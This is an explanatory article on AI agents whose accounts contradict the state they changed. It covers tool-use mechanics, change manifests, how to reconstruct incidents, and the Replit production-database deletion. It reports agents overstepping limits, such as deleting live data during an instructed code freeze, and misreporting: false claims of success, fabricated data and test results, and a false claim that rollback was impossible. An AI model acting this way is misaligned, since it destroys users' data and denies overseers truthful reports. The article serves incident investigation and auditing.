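# Incidents where AI agents misreported the state they had changed

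## What an agent says, what the system holds, and what a change manifest records

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a database connection or a cloud service. People now use agents to change real systems, for example by sorting a folder of files, migrating a database or editing a server's settings. A system's state is what it holds at a given moment, including its files, database rows, settings and backups. When an agent finishes its work, it writes a message about what it did, what resulted and what the user can still undo. This message is the agent's account, and it is often all the user reads.

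An agent misreports when its account contradicts the actual state of the system. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database and wrongly told him that he could not roll the deletion back. In the same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI lost files while the agent reported that it was moving them. Misreports can happen because an agent sees little of the system it is changing.

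### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model uses tools. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the format of their inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its arguments. Other code, usually the developer's application, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation as text. The application repeats this process until the model stops making requests and writes its answer.

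Anthropic's *Bash tool* gives a small example in which a user asks for the Python files in a directory. The model requests the command `ls *.py`, and the application runs it in a shell (the program that executes typed commands) and returns two file names. The model doesn't read the disk directly, so if the application had returned the wrong names, the model's answer would have contained them.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, distinguish the record from the world. The record is everything the agent can see: the task, its past actions, the receipts it got back and its reasoning in between. The world is the state those actions produced, and the record may not describe it correctly. They studied 1,350 runs of a test in which an agent looks up values and commits them to a grid. Agents declared 1,074 of the runs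 done, but in 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value that a receipt in the agent's history had confirmed as set. The receipts accurately confirmed that the value had been written, but not that it was the right value.

The same researchers also tested how a false receipt affects later work. In a simulated set of everyday apps, they stopped an agent after a database write, reset the database to its earlier state, and let a model continue from there. When the record still contained the success receipt, the model completed the whole task 28% of the time, compared with 45% when a failure receipt replaced it (pooled over two models). When the write was still in the database, the success receipt raised completion from 38% to 49%. This suggests that models don't always check the database before building on a receipt. The researchers had to create the mismatch themselves, because all 72 successful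 writes in the unmanipulated runs had taken effect.

### Where the account and the state part

Command output can be truncated before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives the current limits for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A successful command returns up to roughly 30,000 characters directly. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the rest, which it sees only if it opens the file. A failed command returns an excerpt of roughly 10,000 characters from the start and end of the output, with no file containing the rest. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* page keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note of the total, so when the output is longer, errors printed at the end are lost.

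Claude Code loses more information when it passes part of a job to a subagent (a second agent with its own conversation), because the first agent receives the subagent's final text but none of the tool calls or outputs behind it. The first agent's report to the user then relies on the subagent's report. Some results also omit the cause of a failure. If a command exceeds a memory limit that the user has set, the operating system kills it, and Anthropic notes that nothing in the result names the limit. A result can also be blank, since Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists both the content of a result and its error flag as optional.

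A second weak point is the exit code, the number that a command returns when it ends. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell manual, defines zero as success and any other value as failure. Whether the model receives this number depends on the tool. Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* describes a tool that returns the exit code, the output and the error text in separate fields, and advises checking those fields to see whether a command succeeded. In the sample session in Anthropic's Bash documentation, the tool returns only the printed output.

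Even when an agent receives an exit code, the code can mislead. Programmers often chain commands into a pipeline, where each command's output feeds the next. GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains that a pipeline's exit status is by default that of its last command. If an agent runs `./migrate.sh | tail -n 5` to see the end of a long output, a zero means that `tail` succeeded, but the migration may have failed. Setting the shell option `pipefail` changes this. A nonzero code can also appear when nothing has gone wrong, as when the search program `grep` returns 1 because it found no match.

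Agents also make assumptions that they never check. The direct remedy is a read-after-write check, which means reading the state back immediately after a change to confirm that the change took place, but agents often skip it. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that in one benchmark the strongest predictors of a false claim of completion were long runs of read requests that ended in a declaration of success, with no request that would have changed anything. In another benchmark, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue in its notes that the requested action should have worked, and then to report that it had. Even when a tool does confirm a change, the confirmation may be incomplete. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns in its instructions for reviewing agents' writes that a tool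 may return only "success" while hiding side effects, and that thin feedback does not prove that nothing else changed.

Finally, some facts never enter the conversation. According to Anthropic, the model receives a tool's description and results but never its implementation. An agent that calls a "delete customer" tool cannot tell from the name whether the tool also deletes the customer's orders. Nor can it tell whether a nightly backup exists or whether a second team uses the same disk. Rereading past output would not supply these facts, so the agent has to suspect that they matter and ask for them.

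### Four kinds of misreport

These gaps produce four kinds of misreport, and one incident can contain several.

- The agent claims a change that it never made. Advani calls this false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. His example is an airline agent that confirms a refund of $686 of which the database has no trace.
- The agent makes a change without knowing it. It updates an order, say, and the same call quietly resets the delivery date. The account leaves the second change out.
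- The agent is wrong about what a command will reach. It announces that it will clear a test folder, and the folder turns out to be a link to live data. Here the account is already wrong before anything has happened.
- The agent is wrong about whether something can be restored. The error can run either way: declaring data lost when a backup exists, or promising a backup that does not.

"Misreport" is deliberately weaker than "lie", which implies that the agent believed one thing and asserted another. The evidence from an incident seldom shows what the agent believed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of models that steer a body through an environment, describes agents that reported success after making no progress. The model might have misjudged the state of the task, or it might use the success report as a default way to exit, and observing its behaviour could not show which. A third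 possibility is that output was truncated and the account followed sensibly from the text the model received. None of this rules out deception in a particular case, but establishing intent takes much more than the comparison with the system's state that shows an account was wrong.

### What a change manifest contains

A change manifest lists what a task created, altered, moved or deleted, with values before and after, taken from the systems involved and not from the agent's memory. The closest working model comes from software testing. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) used replicas of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and graded agents on 224 tasks by comparing database tables from before and after each task. If T₀ is a table before the task and T₁ is the same table afterwards, the additions are T₁ \ T₀ (rows only in the later table), the deletions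 are T₀ \ T₁, and the modifications are pairs of rows with the same primary key (unique identifier) but different contents. Taken literally, the two subtractions also include the new and old versions of every modified row, so the primary key is needed to separate modifications from additions and deletions.

The method requires every difference to either match a change the task called for or fall in a field the graders chose in advance to ignore, such as a timestamp. Any other difference counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. A test that checked only for the requested change would miss a change the agent made without knowing it.

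A live system is harder. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own isolated copy, so every difference is the agent's doing, whereas in a company's database other people and programs write at the same time. Their replicas also leave out notifications, which is reasonable for grading and much less so if the agent has just emailed every customer. A manifest for real work therefore needs more fields than a plain comparison of tables:

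| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Object | The file, row, setting or group affected, under a name that identifies it in the system |
| Operation | Create, alter, move or delete, marked as planned or done |
| Before and after | The values, or counts where the objects are many |
| Exit code | The number returned, or a service's equivalent status |
| Environment | Which server, account or copy, and whether it is a test or a production system |
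| Restore point | The saved earlier state that covers this object, or "none" |
| Time | When the change took effect |
| Source | Where the entry came from, such as a directory listing or a database's own log |

The restore point needs its own field because the operation does not determine it. The same command can delete a file that was backed up an hour earlier or one that no backup covers, and only the first can be restored from a backup. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) separates write tools, whose changes someone can correct later, from destructive tools, whose changes nobody can take back. That label is useful for a tool, but it does not show whether a particular change can be reversed.

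The source field guards against tables that are only a longer version of the agent's account. An agent asked to list its changes can produce a neat table from memory, with every field filled in.

A command log records the commands issued and what they returned. *Contract2Tool* (2026), which uses traces of tool calls to learn what the tools do, describes a trace entry with six parts: the state before, the tool, its arguments, the execution status, the output and the state after. A command log leaves out the first and last, which a manifest needs. The logging example in Anthropic's *Bash tool* page, for instance, stores each command and the first 200 characters of its output, which is enough to audit what ran but may not show what changed. In its instructions for reviewers, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) puts every step an assistant took under one heading and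 the resulting changes in the user's accounts under another.

An entry can be written at four points. Before the action, it is a plan, such as a list of the files a deletion would match. A wrong belief about what the action will affect is still harmless only at this point. During the task, a read-after-write check at each step can stop the agent from building on a failed operation. At the end of the task, comparing the whole state can reveal side effects that nobody thought to look for. A later check, such as a monthly audit, can still find an error, but the backup needed to repair it may have expired by then.

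Detection delay is the time between a change and when a person learns of it. The last useful moment is the latest time at which knowing about an actual or planned change would still have altered the outcome.

### An invented example: 40 invoices

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to archive 40 paid invoices by moving them from a folder named `open` to one named `archive`. The agent writes a script that moves the files one by one, diverts error messages to a separate file, and ends by printing "40 invoices processed". Another program has locked three of the files, so those three moves fail. The script continues, prints its last line and exits with code 0, because the final print command succeeded. The agent reads that line and tells the bookkeeper that it has archived all 40 invoices.

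A short manifest of the task might look like this. Every line concerns the production file server and has a snapshot taken at 14:00 as its restore point.

| Line | Time | Object | Operation | Before | After | Exit code | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:01 | Files in `open` | Move (planned) | 40 | 0 expected | none yet | Directory listing |
| 2 | 14:02 | Files in `archive` | Move in (done) | 112 | 149 | 0 | Directory listing |
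| 3 | 14:02 | Files in `open` | Move out (done) | 40 | 3 | 0 | Directory listing |
| 4 | 14:03 | Invoices 0117, 0123 and 0131 | Move (not done) | in `open` | in `open` | not kept | Comparison by file name |

Line 3 contradicts the agent's account, because `open` still holds three files and would be empty if all 40 invoices had moved. Line 2 also shows that the archive grew by only 37, and line 4 identifies the invoices that stayed behind. The exit codes don't indicate a problem. A command log wouldn't either, because it would contain the script, the words "40 invoices processed" and a zero, all of which are consistent with the false account.

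Suppose the company's payment software pays everything in `open` at nine on Friday morning. If nobody catches the error before then, three suppliers will be paid twice. Without a manifest, the detection delay might last until one of them returns the money. With one, the bookkeeper could learn of the error at 14:03 on Wednesday, provided that she reads the manifest or a program compares line 3 with the agent's account.

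## How to reconstruct an incident when the agent's account is unreliable

Real incidents rarely come with a manifest. Someone has to work out afterwards which entries it would have held, using whatever records survive, and compare them with what the agent told the user. The steps are:

1. Copy the logs, the disks and the conversation before anyone attempts a repair.
2. List each claim the agent made, with its time.
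3. Establish the state of the system from a source the agent did not write.
4. Match the claims to the state and classify each mismatch.
5. For each mismatch, ask which manifest entry would have exposed it, when that entry could first have existed, and whether that time came before the last useful moment.

### Copy first, repair later

Repairing the damage changes the evidence. Restoring a database from a backup replaces the damaged state, which may be the most direct trace of what the agent did. A deleted file can often be recovered, but only until new data overwrites it.

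Restarting an agent can destroy records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and found that it deletes log files older than 24 hours early in startup. A user who restarts it two days after an incident to ask what went wrong would therefore wipe the log of that incident. The session transcript, which contains the conversation, the tool calls and their results, is harder to lose because OpenClaw only renames the file when a user deletes the session.

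Model providers' records expire too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, and the law may not require any logs for an ordinary coding agent. The Act also prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026).

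Ezell and colleagues also list what an investigator needs. The first category is activity logs, meaning every input and output of the model and of the code around it. The second is documentation of the system, including the exact model version and its settings. The third is information about the tools, some of which, they note, will not appear in the activity logs. They ask developers to retain details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. These details are the most valuable item on the list for investigating misreports, and the closest to a manifest.

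A log can also record every action but lack the detail needed to tell what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of recorded actions with enough detail to reconstruct them.

### From the claims to the missing entry

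An agent's claims include its plans and promises as well as the results it reports. "I will clear the test folder", "all files moved" and "this cannot be undone" are three separate claims. The investigator should copy the exact words, because a paraphrase easily turns a guess into an assertion.

Only text that reached the user belongs on the list. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcript can contain much more than the user saw, because with some models the program forwards only the text marked as final and withholds the reasoning and tool calls. A mistake in the hidden reasoning is not itself a misreport, though it may help explain one.

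The cleanest way to establish what changed is to compare copies of the disk from before and after the incident. Gruber and Hilgert did this in a laboratory. They saved an image of a virtual machine after each action, compared successive images and filtered out background activity. The comparison showed which files had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, content or timestamp. After a real incident, the earlier copy is more likely to be the previous night's backup, so the comparison also includes everything other people changed during the day. A database's own log or a cloud provider's audit log can then narrow down the time and the account responsible. If there is no earlier copy, the transcript may help a little. OpenClaw's transcript includes the contents of files the agent read or wrote, so an investigator can recover a file as the agent last saw it, but not edits the user made elsewhere.

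Agents often work across several machines, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting on them. If a file server's clock runs three minutes slow, a deletion can appear to come before the command that caused it, so timestamps need care. Reporting templates don't help much with differences of minutes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them. The paper also mentions marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, a simple remedy for uncertainty that works equally well for times recorded to the minute.

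The investigator should compare each claim with the state at the time of the claim, because an agent may truthfully report saving a file that a colleague deletes an hour later. The surviving records may confirm the claim, contradict it, or be insufficient to settle it. Investigators tend to overlook the third possibility and report unverified claims as false. It also helps to check each change against the claims, since a change the agent made unknowingly will have no matching claim.

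In the counterfactual step, it is easy to imagine a perfect manifest after the fact, so the imagined manifest should include only information that some system could have supplied at the time. It could include a list of the files in a folder, but not an entry reading "the user will need this later." An entry must also reach a person or program that could still act on it. If the deletion took two seconds and nobody was watching, an entry written one second in would have made no difference.

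### What each kind of evidence can establish

The ranking below orders sources by how directly they reflect the state and by how many people or programs passed the facts along before the investigator received them.

| Evidence, strongest first | Can establish | Cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System records, such as directory listings, database logs and backups | What existed, what changed and usually when | Why it changed, or what the agent told the user |
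| Command logs and session transcripts | What the agent requested, what came back and what it claimed | What changed, if the output was missing, cut short or wrong |
| The vendor's statement | Facts only the vendor can see, such as whether backups existed | Details the vendor leaves out, or a version of events that happens to suit it |
| The user's posts | What the user saw, did and lost, often with screenshots | What happened in systems the user could not inspect |
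| Press retellings | What people were publicly claiming by a certain date | Independent confirmation, if every article draws on the same posts |
| The agent's later explanation | Where to look next | Any fact by itself, and least of all a motive |

The best source of evidence depends on the question. The transcript shows what the agent told the user better than any database does. Command logs vary a lot in quality. OpenClaw's transcript pairs each tool call with its result and marks errors, but Gruber and Hilgert found that the exit code of a shell command is optional in it. They recommend comparing the transcript with the separate runtime log, because a tool call that appears only in the log may mean that someone has altered the transcript.

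A vendor's statement is most credible when it goes against the vendor's interest. Replit, for example, publicly accepted that its agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". It had little reason to admit that if it were untrue. A vendor's assurance that it has fixed the problem deserves less weight until somebody tests the fix.

Press coverage of the same case shows how a misreport can spread. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, which matches what the agent had told the user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. A Fortune article (2025) published the same day as Hackaday's said the agent had apparently misled him about recovery. An investigator who counted articles would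 have found one on each side, but the successful rollback shows that the data could be recovered.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an incident between people and agents may have no single truth, only different "realities". The warning is fair when the question is whether a user authorised a deletion, because the user and the agent may have understood an instruction differently. It applies much less to whether a row was in a table at a given time.

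### Asking the agent why

Investigators should establish what happened before asking why. Gruber and Hilgert separate these steps, treating the link between an action and its origin as an interpretation of evidence already collected. Users tend to demand an explanation from the agent first, and its reply, often dramatic, becomes the headline.

According to Fortune, the Replit agent admitted under questioning that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked in response to empty queries and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. The agent in the later PocketOS deletion also produced a "confession". A command log can confirm which commands the Replit agent ran, and the conversation can confirm what its instructions were, but neither can confirm that it panicked.

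In a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini CLI file loss, reproduced on the site frontpage, commenters objected to using such texts at all. One, chowells, argued that these tools cannot examine their own thinking, so a model asked why it did something will play the part of a human answering the question. Another, nullc, suggested giving a model a false history in which it did something odd, then asking it why. The model, nullc said, will offer a reason for an action it never took. If that is right, a plausible reason is not evidence of why a model acted, because the model would have produced one whether or not it was true.

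These are programmers' opinions in a forum, but related research points in the same direction. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations by model providers and independent researchers in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Those evaluations examined reasoning that the models wrote before answering. An explanation requested after an incident is further removed from the decision, since the model is responding to a new question, often from an angry user. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin even asked the agent for an apology letter. Goedecke thinks that forcing a model to admit a mistake is generally a bad idea. An agent asked for an apology will probably express regret, whatever caused the deletion.

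The best reply in the thread came from a commenter called gpm, who agreed that models cannot examine their own thinking but said they can read the session. The model may have more of the session than the user does, because some programs don't show the user the full text sent to the model. Even when the user can see everything, a session may be very long, and the model can read it faster, though gpm said it does this less well than he would. He suggested asking, for example, whether the agent knew that a command had failed, and whether it had received the full output or a truncated version. Another commenter found it strange to expect a good answer from the model that had gone wrong with the same text, but finding an error message in a log is a different task from deciding what to do next, and a model can fail at one and manage the other.

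Both sides can be right, because they have different questions in mind. Anyone with the log can check the answer to "Which command created the folder, and what did it return?" An investigator who asks "Why did you ignore the error?" assumes that the agent saw an error and ignored it, and encourages the agent to invent an explanation. The Gemini CLI agent wrote that its command to create a folder had "likely failed silently". The word "likely" marks this as a guess, so the investigator should treat it as a lead, look up what the command returned and check whether the folder exists.

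Even the useful kind of answer has limits. In a long session, OpenClaw replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, so the model may be answering from the summary. The investigator should also ask the question in a copy of the session with the tools switched off, so that the agent can't start repairing things. Anything the agent says about the state of the system, or about what the user can restore, should be added to the list of claims with the time it was said.

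Rerunning the task doesn't settle the cause. Gruber and Hilgert held everything they could control constant and still could not get identical behaviour from OpenClaw. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Reproducing the error therefore shows that an explanation is possible, but failing to reproduce it doesn't rule that explanation out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) mentions a technique in which software rebuilds a failed model's decision state from recovered files, but an outside investigator of a commercial agent usually has only text to work with.

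### Incident databases

Two public collections of cases lack the records needed to reconstruct an incident. Ezell and colleagues found that both are missing activity logs, system details and tool information, because they rely on press reports or information people volunteer.

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from publicly documented allegations and do not independently adjudicate every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An editor files a source, such as a news article, as a report, then writes or updates an entry on the event. The entry is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters, with words like "reportedly" where the facts are uncertain. It should give the date of the event, but if the sources don't include one, editors may use the date of the first harm, then of a filing or first report, and finally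 of publication. Dates in the database are therefore a poor basis for calculating how long an incident went undetected. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty, including about causes, is unavoidable.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Gemini CLI loss, *Incident 1178*, has only one press article attached. The most useful part of the entry is the editor's note, which links to the user's bug report and to what the editor calls a "purported" record of the full session. That record is a command log, which makes it much stronger evidence than the article, even though the user may have edited it before posting.

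The other collection belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models from OpenAI pick out the events that count as AI incidents or hazards. When an event enters the monitor, another model writes its title and summary using the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets. The monitor adds further articles for only about four days. A correction that a newspaper prints two weeks later is therefore unlikely to reach the summary. The OECD states that it does not verify the accuracy of the articles.

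The monitor's entry on the same file loss, OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks*, merges it with a separate security flaw that allowed outsiders to extract data. According to the generated summary, Google issued urgent patches to address "these" harms. A reader could easily conclude that Google had patched whatever destroyed the user's files, but the entry contains no evidence of that. Such entries are useful for finding a case and the names of the people involved. The next step is to follow the links back to the first post, the vendor's statement and, if available, a session log.

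### The 40 invoices by the clock

Suppose nobody kept a manifest in the invented invoice example, and one of the three suppliers calls the following Tuesday to return a duplicate payment. Before moving any files, the bookkeeper copies both folders, the script, the file of diverted error messages and the agent's session. She can put together a timeline from these copies and the file server's two snapshots from Wednesday, taken at 14:00 and 20:00.

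| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wednesday 14:00 | All 40 invoices are in `open` | Server snapshot |
| Wednesday 14:02 | Three of the 40 moves fail because the files are locked | Error file |
| Wednesday 14:03 | The agent reports that it has archived all 40 | Session transcript |
| Wednesday 20:00 | Three of the 40 are still in `open` | Server snapshot |
| Friday 09:00 | The software pays those three a second time | Payment records |
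| Tuesday 10:30 | A supplier calls | Bookkeeper's note |

The agent made one claim about the result, at 14:03, and the evening snapshot contradicts it for three invoices. The error file rules out the possibility that somebody moved them back during the afternoon, which the snapshot alone could not do. This is a partial false success, since the other 37 invoices did reach the archive.

The detection delay lasted five days, 20 hours and 28 minutes, from 14:02 on Wednesday to 10:30 the following Tuesday, and ended only because a supplier was honest. People often catch what automatic checks miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents.

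If the bookkeeper needs five minutes to move three files, the error had to be found by 08:55 on Friday. The first entry that could have revealed it is the count of files left in `open` after the moves, which a directory listing could have supplied at 14:02 on Wednesday, almost 43 hours earlier. The planned entry at 14:01 would not have helped, because it recorded the expectation that `open` would end up empty. A comparison on Thursday night would have prevented the double payments just as well as one at 14:03 on Wednesday, but a weekly check on Friday afternoon would have been too late. If the payments had gone out at 14:10 on Wednesday, only a check within about three minutes of the listing would have worked.

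The bookkeeper might still ask the agent what happened. It might answer that it was "overconfident" and that its script sent the error messages to a file the agent never opened. She has no way to look up whether it was overconfident, but she can verify the rest by reading the script and searching the session for any command that opened the file.

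## The Replit database deletion and the false claim that it could not be undone

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent about nine days on Replit trying "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. He wanted a web app on top of a database of business contacts. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

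Most of the evidence comes from Lemkin's almost daily posts about the project, which often included screenshots of what the agent had written. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The posts are therefore good evidence of what the agent told him, weaker evidence of what he told the agent, and only indirect evidence of what happened in the database.

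### Nine days in July

News reports date the same posts differently. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives 13 July as Day 4 of the experiment, which makes 18 July Day 9. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* says Lemkin described the deletion on a Thursday evening, 17 July in the United States. The copies of his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) are dated 18 July, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates his post about the rollback to 19 July. Time zones probably explain most of this, since an evening post in California appears the next morning in Europe. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that he saw the news on Friday morning, which also fits. The timeline below uses US dates as far as the reports allow.

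| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 July | Lemkin blogs that he built a prototype in a few hours | The Register |
| 16 July | He complains of fake data, fake reports and a false claim about a test | Runtime |
| 17 July | He and the agent rewrite the app's core pages; later he finds the database empty, and in the evening he posts about the deletion | LatestLY, Runtime |
| 17 or 18 July | The agent tells him that a rollback is impossible | LatestLY |
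| 18 July | He reports that the rollback worked | LatestLY |
| 20 July | Masad responds in public; Lemkin reports that the agent has broken another freeze | LatestLY, The Register |

The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change a program. Lemkin's freeze consisted of written instructions, so the agent was still able to make changes. The file `replit.md` included the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and, according to Hackaday, a rule to "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, a post on Lemkin's own site, also counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and reported that the agent violated it within seconds. He concluded that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one.

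Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss on returning to the project. In his first post about it, he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". The attached screenshot showed a message in which the agent said the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as writing in the thread that he caught the problem when his batch processing (a job that works through many records) failed and he pushed the agent to explain why. Both accounts can be true if he found the failed job when he came back.

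The agent then admitted the deletion in answer to a leading question, which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" An agent might well say yes to that even if it had deleted nothing. Masad's public admission is much better evidence that the agent deleted data from the production database, which holds a company's live records.

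### The command in the screenshots

The screenshots show one command, `npm run db:push`. npm runs scripts in JavaScript projects, and each project defines its own `db:push`. The agent also mentioned Drizzle, a database library, which suggests that the script was the usual one, which changes the database to match the table definitions in the code. Such a change can destroy data, because dropping a table deletes every row in it. In a forum thread, *Drizzle + Turso Migration Problem*, a programmer complained that `db:push` was trying to create a table he already had, and feared that it would erase everything stored there. One puzzled user's report about a different set-up shows only that the danger is plausible.

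The agent's confession is not quite consistent, though. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as saying that it ran the command after it "saw the database appeared empty", and that it thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Taken literally, this means the rows were missing before the command ran and the command found nothing to change. Yet in the same confession the agent takes responsibility for destroying all the production data. SaaStr's later account keeps the same odd order, with the empty queries before the destructive commands.

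Several explanations are possible. The agent may have run the command twice, emptying the tables the first time and confessing to the second. It may have reported the steps in the wrong order, or something else may have cleared the data. The Register reports that Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program) without deleting a database. Programmers sometimes write tests that wipe the tables first, which is harmless on a test copy but deletes real records if the test runs on live data. There's no direct evidence that this happened here, but the published posts don't rule it out.

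Masad did not name a command in his statement. He promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had presumably not established the cause by 20 July. Most reports treat the push as the cause, and it is the most likely one, but the evidence for it is a confession that contradicts itself.

The agent could reach live records because Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and live data, according to SaaStr, which said Lemkin's team had not realised this. A command that would normally have affected only a developer's test copy therefore affected the live data.

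### What the agent got wrong

The day before the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and had lied about a unit test. After the deletion, he wrote that it had lied about the unit tests again, claiming that they passed. If he is right, the agent falsely reported success, but the test output isn't public, so the only evidence is his account. The failed batch job doesn't show that the unit tests failed, because a program can pass every unit test and still break as a whole.

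Fake data is harder to detect than a false statement because the invented records are in the system. If an agent fills a table with made-up people and reports that the table is full, a read-after-write check will pass. Someone has to compare the records with the outside world to find the error, as with the wrong grid values in the tests by Pakhomov and colleagues.

The agent's first message about the loss correctly reported that the data was gone but left out the cause. The agent wrote that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", and said it was the cause only after Lemkin pressed it. Lemkin called this hiding. Alternatively, the agent may no longer have had the earlier command in its context and may have been reporting only that it found the database empty, and the screenshots don't show which explanation is correct.

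The agent said that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. These claims were the clearest misreport of the case, because the rollback worked.

The confession also overstated the damage in another way. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", and 80 Level repeated that Lemkin had spent months on the database. By TechTarget's count, he had been vibe coding for eight days, and on Day 7 he described himself as three and a half days into his latest project. The app was therefore only days old, though the contacts may have been older. When Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to the Replit team, it understated what it had done, and he complained that the letter was "full of half truths" and hid the worst facts. Asked to rate the severity of its actions, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100.

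### The 4,000 invented people

Lemkin's post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, and the story changed as people retold it. In the popular version, the agent deleted the database and then invented 4,000 people to hide what it had done. The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) adds that the tool lied to cover its tracks. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes an attempted cover-up using fabricated reports and user data. The generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also describes the agent inventing data to cover up the error.

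The Register reports only that Lemkin, in a video on LinkedIn, described "other errors", including a 4,000-record database full of fictional people. It does not say what the fake database was for. Even the body of the Cybernews article connects the fake data with concealing "bugs and issues", a phrase from Lemkin's complaint the day before the deletion. SaaStr's long account accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but never mentions the 4,000 fictional people.

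The cover-up version also fits poorly with other evidence. The agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty, which would be strange if it had filled the database with records for 4,000 people to hide the deletion. That number also doesn't match the lost records, which covered 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. And Lemkin said in the video that the agent had been lying to him "all weekend", but the deletion came to light on a Thursday.

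The story that the agent created fake records to cover up the deletion began with Lemkin, who wrote that it "hid and lied about" the deletion. But the examples he gave were the false test results and having to press the agent for an explanation. Without the session log, nobody can rule out that some fake records appeared after the deletion. Still, I'd want to see at least one dated record before believing it, and headline writers more likely combined two separate failures.

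A manifest would show a deletion as a falling row count. It would have shown the invented people as 4,000 new rows, which looks like progress, so the entry would also have needed to show where the rows came from. A label such as "imported from the contact list" or "written by the agent" would be enough for the user to tell which he had.

### A rollback that worked

Replit saves checkpoints of a project, and a rollback returns the project to one of them. According to Replit's quick-start guide at the time, quoted by The Stack, a rollback would undo edits by the user and the AI "as well as any database changes". The agent's claim that rollbacks did not cover databases contradicted this published guide. The agent also claimed that no version survived, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

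The guide said that a rollback affects the "entire development environment", which could suggest that it does not restore a production database. In Lemkin's project, development and production shared one database. The setup that let the agent delete live data probably also let an ordinary rollback restore it. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. The agent's statement was false in July 2025 but would be close to true of a default rollback today, so anyone checking such a claim needs the documentation that applied when it was made.

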